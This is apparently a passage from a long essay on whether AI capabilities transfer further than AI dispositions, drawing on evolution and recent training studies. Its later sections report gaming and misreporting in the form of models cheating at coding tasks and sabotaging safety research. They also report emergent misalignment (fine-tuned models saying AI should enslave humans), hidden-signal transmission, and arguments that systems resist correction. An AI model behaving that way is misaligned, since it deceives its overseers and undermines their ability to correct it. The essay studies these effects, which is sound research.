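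People also extend their motives by reasoning. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond should also give money to save children far away, because distance makes no moral difference. Matthew Lindauer and colleagues tested a version of this argument in 2020. People who read it gave more to charity than people who read no appeal, and it raised donations about as much as a picture of a child in need did.

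Arguments can also affect what people do outside an experiment. In another 2020 study, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 university students to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Among students whose campus food purchases they could track, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class on meat and stayed at 52% after the class on charity. The students also had a discussion and could watch a video, so the written argument may not have caused the change.

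Hume would reply that these arguments work only on people who already care about something. Singer's reader, for example, has to want to save the child in the pond. That is probably right, but reasoning can still extend that concern to people the reader has never seen and who show no cues of kinship or friendship. Reasoning can even lead people to use one motive to weaken another, as when someone who wants to be healthier takes a drug to reduce her appetite.

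### How clean is the division?

Motives seem to originate in more specialised systems than reasoning does. Hunger and thirst have their own cells, whereas people use largely the same frontal areas for analogies, deductions and puzzles about shapes. But reasoning also draws on specialised systems for understanding objects and other minds, and motives also depend on general processes of comparison, learning and reflection. The difference is greatest between a simple drive such as thirst and abstract reasoning, and much smaller between concern for other people and the ability to understand them.

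This supports the premise, in the argument from evolution, that human motives did not come to aim at fitness. Each well-understood drive responds to something more immediate, such as salty blood or a childhood spent in the same house, and keeps responding even when doing so does not increase fitness.

A motive can transfer to very different situations even if it does nothing for fitness. Someone who gives money to strangers on another continent is acting on concern for others in a situation that none of her foraging ancestors faced, just as an engineer reasons about problems they never faced. Showing that human motives don't aim at fitness therefore doesn't show that they transfer less far than human abilities. That would require comparing how well each works in new situations, and it is much less clear what working well would mean for motives.

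## What differs between the human case and the training of a neural network?

The argument from evolution depends on the assumption that training a neural network resembles natural selection in the relevant respects. A difference between the two matters only if it affects how far abilities or motives spread.

### Building a learner or setting its weights

Natural selection affects the connections in a brain only indirectly. It changes genes, which contain rules for growing a brain, and the brain then learns for itself. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly.

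Zador (2019) shows in *A critique of pure learning* that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it holds less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. A person can therefore inherit only general rules for wiring the brain, although a genome could list every connection in a worm with 302 neurons.

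Zador suggests that this limit favours rules that serve many purposes. The visual cortex, for example, has much the same wiring as the auditory cortex. If he is right, some of people's generality comes from a constraint that gradient descent does not impose, and we may expect too much transfer from a network if we judge by the human case.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea by having a small network, the "genome", generate the weights of a larger one. With a genome 322 times smaller than itself, the larger network recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before any further training. But the genome didn't help that network learn to recognise clothes. The benefit was clearer for a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for moving forward. Without a genome, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on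 its back, whereas with one it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

Language models are limited instead by their number of weights. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has about 1.1 billion weights and was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. That is more than 4,600 tokens per weight, so the model cannot memorise most of its training text and has to rely on patterns. A network's lack of a genome therefore makes people a somewhat worse guide to how far its abilities will spread, but perhaps not much worse.

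### Mathematics in the training text

Natural selection never favoured skill at mathematics, whereas developers deliberately train language models on mathematics. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three broad categories of pretraining data: mathematical content, computer code and general text. Two mathematical collections alone make up 6.4% of the training data described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

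When a model trained on algebra solves an equation, it is more like a student who has taken algebra lessons than like our species moving from foraging to algebra. To see how a model handles a novel domain, researchers have to keep that domain out of its training.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models on 10,000 sums in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the models could then solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0. When the training included 64 problems with zero, a model that had first learned English got more than 60% right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Models that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples, even though the English text contained no mathematical symbols and almost no numerals.

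The failure does not show that people transfer better, because these models were tiny by current standards and a person who had seen "0" only at the end of "10" might not know how to use it either. Babylonian scribes, for example, had a mark for an empty place but did not treat zero as a number.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a broader test. The researchers trained a model, talkie, on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed it a few short programs in the language Python and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each. It solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, they gave it a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model of the same design trained on web text did far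 better. Talkie's performance improved slowly with model size. Some later text had slipped into the training data, so talkie may have had some knowledge from after 1930.

This difference makes human transfer a much worse guide to interpreting a model's success in a subject. A model that is good at both law and chemistry may have transferred skills from one to the other, or it may just have been trained on a lot of text about both.

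### How much a learner reads

Children learn to talk from much less language than models train on. Estimates for American children range from about 2 million to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age 12. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The table counts each token as three-quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of the child's total |
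|---|---|---|
| Child by age 12 | up to 84 million | 1 |
| talkie, from Levine and colleagues | 195 billion | 2,300 |
| Smallest model in *K2-Horizon* | 3.8 trillion | 45,000 |
| *Motif 3* | 9.4 trillion | 110,000 |

Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need more than a million years to hear as much as Motif 3 read.

Children learn from sight and touch as well as words, but Zador finds a similar gap in vision. One system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million questions with answers. A child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year.

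Zador thinks evolution accounts for much of the difference, since it drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals. He therefore compares the training of a network with evolution and childhood learning combined. However, whatever evolution gained from those lives had to fit into a genome of less than a gigabyte.

Models also learn from far more examples than people do, which makes people a worse guide to how models transfer what they learn. A person who learns a trade from a few hundred examples has to get a lot out of each one, while a model trained on millions of similar cases can do well with less transfer. The model's wide competence is therefore weaker evidence of a general mechanism than a person's would be. It is also less clear how well a model would do in a field that people have written very little about.

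### Separate drives and shared weights

Hunger and thirst have their own cells outside the cortex, and learning algebra does not alter them. In a language model, the same weights carry skills and dispositions, and any training can change both. (The weights may still contain internal divisions, and researchers have found some.)

Shared weights could make dispositions easier to shape. Genes have to rely on crude cues, such as years spent living with a sibling. Post-training starts after a model has learned what people mean by honesty, so it could in principle attach a disposition to that concept. But training meant only to add a skill might weaken the disposition.

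Human drives also keep supplying rewards throughout life, whereas raters and automatic checks usually stop rewarding a model when its training ends. After that, the model has only the dispositions that training left in its weights. These differences make people a worse guide to a model's dispositions, but they don't show whether those dispositions will spread more or less widely than human motives do.

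### Testing and trying again

Natural selection cannot plan ahead or restart from an earlier version of a species, whereas developers can plan a model's training, test the model and retrain it. For example, when training on mathematics made the smallest K2-Horizon model's answers too uniform, its developers alternated mathematics with coding.

Developers can also choose data for the traits they want. Levine and colleagues wanted talkie to converse without modern habits, so they trained it on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing. But they also had a modern Claude model grade its replies, and after this training a smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of online lists. The developers noticed this and hope to use models trained only on old text as graders in future.

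For dispositions, this difference probably weakens the comparison with evolution more than any other difference does. Nobody was trying to make people care about fitness, so the fact that they don't is weak evidence about what a deliberate attempt could achieve.

Steven Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that deliberate design has limits too. He imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them hunger, pain and a taste for sweet things, tried them out in Africa and corrected the faults she found. If she came back today, she would find contraception, ice cream and people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Her tests were sound but covered only the choices people had at the time. Anyone building an AI system that can invent things has the same problem.

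Unlike Ev, developers can keep supervising a system instead of leaving it alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that supervision matters a great deal but doubts that people will be able to keep up once a system makes discoveries by itself.

### Culture and the human leap

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn" in AI. He thinks human abilities grew suddenly because culture removed an obstacle that AI training does not have.

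Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. In a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while selection changes the genes once. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. But if people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

AI developers have no comparable lost learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into one long training run, and the model learns from what people have already written down. Pope therefore expects new abilities to come with new training data rather than in a sudden general burst. He allows that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or collected their own data.

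Pope also rejects the evolutionary evidence about motives. Modern people's brains learned in a modern environment from the start, rather than learning in an ancestral one and then moving, so comparing modern people with foragers is like comparing two separately trained models. This is a good argument about learned tastes but a weaker one about inborn drives, which people today share with their foraging ancestors.

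The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the fact that the opposite happened should count as some reason for concern.

Pope replied that an event supports a theory only if the event is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If culture alone made the human leap almost certain, we learn almost nothing from it about whether learning systems in general tend to make such leaps. The reasoning is correct, but the conclusion depends on being nearly sure that culture alone would have produced the leap. There is reason to be less sure, because culture does not explain why a chimpanzee with human teachers learns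 so much less than a child. If culture alone gave the leap an even chance, and a general tendency would have made it certain, then observing the leap doubles the odds that the tendency exists.

Byrnes agreed in 2025 that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thought Pope had explained only part of the human leap. People pass on ideas, but they also select the good ones and build on them. Byrnes imagines mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They get no new information, yet they come out knowing more mathematics because they can tell which ideas make sense. Human judgement also works in fields like law and military strategy, where no software can check the reasoning as it can check a formal proof.

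Selection matters because models that produce new truths tend to produce new errors too, and someone has to tell them apart. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose both materials with particular properties and changes to DNA sequences, then compared the proposals with data from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. The proposed explanation is that such data lead a model to give more weight to statements it has never seen, including false ones. If half of the plausible new statements are true, the model will produce one falsehood for every discovery.

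Byrnes wrote that the models then available to the public did not select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree, and that no AI had independently proved a long-standing conjecture. Mathematical results from 2026 have made this account outdated. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and to a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down in finite time. Such work involves rejecting ideas that fail as well as producing new ones.

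Models have made less progress in accumulating discoveries. A model does not usually change its own weights when it discovers something, but published results can enter the training text of later models. The training text for *Motif 3*, for example, runs to March 2026. Mathematics has unusually reliable checks, so these results are weaker evidence of how well models judge ideas in law or strategy.

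If Byrnes is right about what caused the human leap, the human case becomes a better guide to AI as models learn to select ideas and build on them, even though training a model is very different from natural selection.

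## How far do the capabilities of trained networks transfer?

A single language model can now prove theorems, write programs and explain a contract. It might do this with one general mechanism, or with separate mechanisms that formed in the same weights. Han and colleagues examined six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights to find out which.

### Specialised parts

One study used 46 tasks from four domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain. Eight tasks were about language, 20 about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine about how objects behave, and nine about other people. Each problem was paired with a slightly different one that had a different answer. For example, 86 + 15 was paired with 86 + 16, and a story in which Ali wins a competition was paired with one in which he loses.

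Han and colleagues scored each neuron, or unit of the network, by multiplying two quantities: how much its activity differed between the twins, and how strongly a small change in that activity would push the model from one answer towards the other. A neuron with a high score probably helps to produce the answer. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%.

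The researchers then tested whether the neurons affected accuracy. While the model worked on one task, they gave the top neurons for another task the activity those neurons would have had on the twin problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table breaks down the results by the domain of the disturbed neurons.

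| Neurons disturbed | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. In one demonstration, a model explained what heat does to a rubber band. It made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were switched off, and it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions when its physical neurons were switched off.

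Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so the pattern might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. As a control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. It got 77% of the language problems right but only 3% to 9% of the others, where guessing would give 25%. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The finer divisions therefore seem to appear only in models that can solve the problems. Shared wording may still explain part of the result, because seven of the nine physical tasks had the same layout. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after the researchers controlled for whole-sentence similarity, but more weakly than when they controlled only for shared vocabulary.

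The specialisation is also a matter of degree. For the top 5% of neurons, rather than the top 0.1%, the overlap between tasks was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

The same models got between 81% and 85% of the problems right in every domain, so specialised parts and broad competence can coexist. Specialised regions in a human brain are therefore no reason to expect a person to be good at only a few things. They are also weak evidence that natural selection designed each region, because gradient descent produced similar divisions that nobody had designed. Han and colleagues suggest that the divisions stop new learning in one domain from overwriting what a model has learned about another. If so, the divisions might also stop learning in one domain from improving performance in another.

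### Do benchmark scores share a general factor?

Models also resemble people in that those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in human test scores.

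Part of the general factor in benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, just as adults would beat toddlers on any set of tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted each benchmark for the models' release dates, and the first factor's share of the variation the benchmarks shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, which is still a large general factor.

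The general factor may be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. The last group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a creativity factor among 83 models that remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, which also suggests that a single factor does not account for all the differences among models.

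In models, as in people, a general factor need not come from a general mechanism. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the general factor in models' scores. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Han and colleagues' separate sets of neurons could also produce a strong general factor if increasing model size and training data improved every set at once.

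Epoch AI also found a much weaker pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well at long tasks on a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, so Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Better evidence would come from training a model in one domain and testing it in another.

### Training in one domain

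Many researchers have studied transfer using reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for good answers. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained this way with the versions they started from, using 16 benchmarks that covered mathematics, coding and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained in and lost 3.2 points in others.

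Results varied widely among the models behind these averages. Only ten of the 18 models improved in their own domains, and 12 got worse outside them. Three models account for the average loss outside, and the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points there. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a version with 14 billion weights gained about 25 points in coding and 24 elsewhere.

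The developers of these models had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, coding or knowledge-heavy subjects. None improved significantly overall outside its own domain. Training in mathematics helped with coding, but training in either made the model worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects. The result depended partly on the starting model. A different model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

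In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled a collection of problems called GURU and trained models on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose even when the training was in another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, on predicting what a program will do, and on questions about tables improved much less unless the model had trained on that kind of problem.

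Cheng, Hao and colleagues' explanation is that the starting models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and almost any reinforcement learning helped them use it. If so, gains that look like transfer between domains come mostly from broad pretraining. This is plausible, but they did not vary the pretraining data. Testing it would require pretraining similar models with and without a subject, then giving them the same reinforcement learning.

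Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. In one experiment, a model trained only on the more difficult mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on a mathematics competition than the same model trained on the full range, but 9.2 points lower on easy programming problems.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, report much larger transfer. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on algorithmic puzzles, and its score rose from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry, though it had practised neither. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, because the training also rewarded answers in the required format, and the model may have initially lost marks for formatting as well as for geometry. Transfer between formal subjects can be substantial but isn't reliable, since training on algebra slightly lowered scores on a set of visual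 puzzles written out as text.

### How the same lessons can help one model and harm another

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3, with 14 billion weights, and Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion. Both improved on most of the mathematics benchmarks. On each of five benchmarks of knowledge and planning, one model improved and the other got worse.

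| Benchmark | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Health-care examination questions | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Other science questions | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |

Several of these changes are small. The Gemma model had also already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had not, so the models differed in more than their companies' designs. Still, the results show that practice in mathematics does not consistently make a model better or worse at planning.

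The paper's explanation treats an answer as the product of two steps, in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies more common if they earn rewards, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. For a single training problem, the rule is

*p*(after) ∝ *p*(before) × *r*ᶜ

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks a given strategy on a new problem, and *r* is the factor by which training changed that strategy's probability on the training problem. The exponent *c* measures how similarly the model treats the two problems. The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. When there are many training problems, each contributes its own factor to the product.

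Suppose practice makes a model write an equation 80% of the time instead of 40%, so *r* = 2, and work through the possible cases 20% of the time instead of 60%, so *r* = 1/3. On a new problem where it used to choose each strategy half the time, and where *c* = 1, it will write an equation about 86% of the time and work through the cases about 14% of the time. Its score will rise from 50% to 86% if only the equation works, but fall to 14% if only working through the cases works, even though the model is still as good at working through cases as it was before. If *c* = 0, practice won't change the model's choices or its score on the new problem.

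Two models can respond differently to the same lessons because they start with different preferences among strategies and treat different problems as similar.

The researchers tested whether Qwen's strategies had shifted by comparing its answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear among the 16 earlier ones. Those strategies might have been new, or the original model might have used them too rarely to appear in 16 answers. The theory cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes a fixed set of strategies.

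The theory also matches the benchmark results only in a general way. Like Thorndike and Woodworth's account of transfer in people, it would be much more convincing if researchers first measured the similarity between tasks and then used it to predict which scores would rise.

### Do models reason better about some subjects than others?

The subject of a problem also affects how well models reason, as it does with people. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that the models they tested did better on Wason's card task when the rule described a familiar situation, such as skydivers needing parachutes, than when it was arbitrary. The models were also more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. An argument such as "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid,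 but its false conclusion makes that easy to miss.

In 2025, Leonardo Bertolazzi and two colleagues examined the internal representations of language models to find out why plausibility affects their judgements of logical validity. They found that the models represented validity and plausibility in similar ways. The more similar the two representations were, the more plausibility affected a model's judgements of validity, and separating them made the models more accurate.

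Language models show content effects even though they did not evolve a mechanism for detecting cheats or hazards. A general learner can therefore acquire these effects, so they alone don't show that people have such a mechanism. But the models learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up the effects of specialised human mechanisms, so the finding is not strong evidence that people lack them.

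### The reach of the strongest models

Most of the models in these experiments are small and at least a year old. The strongest current models can do far more. AI models contributed to the counterexample that settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, so they could not simply have copied the answer from their training text.

This is good evidence that models can go beyond their examples. It is weaker evidence of transfer between domains, because developers train models heavily on mathematics and code. It also doesn't show whether the models got better at mathematics because their general ability improved or because developers trained them on more mathematics, which are Epoch AI's two explanations.

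Models can learn much narrower skills from images. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, which covers a Stanford report, describes models that trained on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. They improved on familiar designs but not on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands, though a child who can tell the time would hardly notice thinner hands.

### Breadth is not the same as transfer

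Some researchers think a language model's range is less impressive than it looks. Centaur is a model trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) argues that Centaur is not domain-general, because all it ever does is continue a story about somebody in an experiment.

This is true of the model's procedure, but it makes the test for generality too strict. A student taking written exams in law and chemistry also follows the same procedure in both, reading questions and writing answers. Transfer occurs if learning one subject improves the student's work in the other, and we can't infer that from the number of subjects or the sameness of the procedure.

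The GURU results suggest that much of a model's breadth may come from training on many domains. Some transfer clearly occurs, for example between mathematics and coding, but nobody knows how much of a frontier model's breadth depends on it.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained them for, to see whether their scores still rise with general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and models that researchers deliberately trained without data on a subject, such as talkie, are much weaker than frontier models.

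## Do the dispositions of trained networks spread as far as their capabilities?

Developers are usually pleased when training in mathematics also raises a model's coding scores, but the spread of a disposition can be less welcome. Suppose a company trains a model to be polite to customers, and the model then flatters everyone it deals with, including suppliers and job applicants. The effect of the training is broad, but flattery is not quite what the company wanted. How widely a disposition spreads and whether it is the intended one are separate questions, and the claim that capabilities generalise further than dispositions could be about either.

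The claim is also hard to test because skills and dispositions have no common scale. Nobody can say whether solving ten more geometry problems in every hundred is a bigger change than telling ten fewer lies. Tests of dispositions also depend on somebody's idea of good behaviour, and the caution that suits a doctor might spoil a novelist's work.

### What corrects a mistaken value?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky bases the claim on feedback. When a system has a false belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". He sees nothing that hits back at a goal which works well in the trainers' tests but would be harmful elsewhere. The argument goes roughly like this:

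1. A false belief makes predictions and plans fail, whatever the system is trying to do.
2. Training and the system's own reasoning therefore tend to correct false beliefs, even in situations the trainers never thought about.
3. An unintended value does not make plans fail by the system's own standards.
4. Only the trainers will correct it, and only if they notice it.

*Conclusion:* as a system enters new situations, its mistakes about the world tend to shrink, but its unintended values remain.

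For example, a model might learn the false rule that the answer to a problem with logarithms nearly always begins with 2. If it uses this rule to design a suspension bridge, the bridge will behave wrongly in a simulated storm, and a model trying to make the design work has a reason to look for the error. A model might also come to want people to depend on it, if raters rewarded flattery along with kindness. It may notice this desire, but no failed calculation will show that the desire is wrong, so whether it tries to change will depend on what else it wants.

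Careless training also does less damage to capabilities than to dispositions. A developer who meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model, whereas one who rewarded the wrong behaviour might get a model with the wrong values.

The argument is weaker for a system that developers keep supervising. Step 3 may also have an exception. A model that wanted to do what its developers intend would count misunderstanding their intentions as a failure, and could discover the mistake by asking them. But they would first have to give it that desire, and Yudkowsky doubts in the same essay that they can, because almost any other goal gives a system a reason to resist correction.

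### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), mainly because judging a result is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, people can firmly oppose creating a new plague without knowing how to create one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it.

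Millidge finds some support in how developers train models. They often use a reward model, which scores another model's answers and can be a small addition to a large language model. Values are also easy to learn from text because people write about them so much. A model that is uncertain whether an outcome is good can play safe by treating it as bad, whereas one that is uncertain how to build something has to experiment.

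Quintin Pope, who rejected the evidence from evolution, is optimistic for a simpler reason. He expects that training a model to act a certain way in one situation will mainly make it act similarly in similar situations.

Millidge shows that a model can learn a great deal about human values, as current models have. But this knowledge is a capability, and a model that can tell kindness from flattery may still flatter. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how developers could turn such knowledge into motives, and adds that a model trained hard to maximise a reward model's score may find bad answers that score highly. Pope's claim is about how training affects behaviour, so researchers can test it directly.

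### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In the best-known test, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on a fairly small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

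Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on the same insecure code did not have a similar effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responded to the intention behind the examples. An assistant that secretly gives people insecure code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the model may have learned to act like such an assistant.

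The misbehaviour spread more to tasks that resembled the training data. Models trained on flawed code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write their answers as code. The researchers also trained models on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and these models misbehaved most when a question resembled the number tasks. This partly fits Pope's expectation that similar situations matter most, but he would not have predicted that flawed code would lead to talk of enslaving people.

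Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that when models learned to cheat at programming tasks used in a company's real reinforcement learning, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging AI safety research.

Misalignment can even spread through data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers had this model generate sequences of numbers and removed every sequence containing a number with known bad associations. Training on the rest could still make another model misaligned.

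The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of examples and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They measured each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become. If a model deceived people in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, it had risen 20 of a possible 40 points, so the change was 0.5.

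The average change ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B. It did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training method, which altered only some parts of that model. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. But these problems don't explain the differences among the other six models.

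Models that looked equally misaligned on the usual questions often misbehaved in different ways. Among pairs with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Domingues and colleagues list several competing explanations of emergent misalignment. Training may strengthen a villainous character the model learned about in pretraining, the model may respond to the intention the examples imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

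### Can good behaviour spread in the same way?

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that a disposition trained in one domain can spread to others (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). They gave two models the same reinforcement learning for 95% of their training. For the other 5%, one model continued with standard tasks, while the other had conversations about health and received rewards for beneficial behaviour, such as being honest about uncertainty.

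The second model scored higher on 17 of the 19 tests that were not about health and significantly lower on one, with an average gain of 11 percentage points. One test used impossible programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. A third model practised beneficial behaviour in many subjects and did better than the standard model on 44 of 53 tests.

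The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations as the third model but rewarded it only for being helpful and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on any of the ten tests. The rewards therefore mattered more than the topic of the conversations.

This spread is modest in one respect, because the training rewarded honesty about medicine and some of the tests measured the same disposition on other subjects. Developers still want this kind of spread, and it is wider than the transfer Hu and colleagues found for skills, where models trained in one domain got slightly worse at others on average. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different models and tests.

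Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. A model with the beneficial training lost 8 points on a general test of misalignment, while a model from before the reinforcement learning lost 36. But the first model had gone through much more training of every kind, which alone might have made its behaviour harder to change.

Training a model on documents about good behaviour seems to have much less effect than rewarding it for behaving well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. In midtraining, the stage after pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems that behaved well. Another was trained on the same number about AI systems that behaved badly, and the third was trained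 on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one that had read about good behaviour doing best. In realistic conversations, the two versions that had read documents did about equally well on most tests. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three had about the same average score. On one test of concern for people's welfare, the version that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour.

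The three versions were equally good at science questions and programming contests, so differences in ability can't explain these results. All three had practised reasoning in the same way, so their equal ability doesn't show that abilities spread further than dispositions. OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and other kinds might work better. Still, the result fits the distinction between knowing about a disposition and having it. The documents gave the model plenty of information about how an AI might behave, but this affected its answers mainly when the questions resembled the documents.

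### Does a model learn the value or the habit that goes with it?

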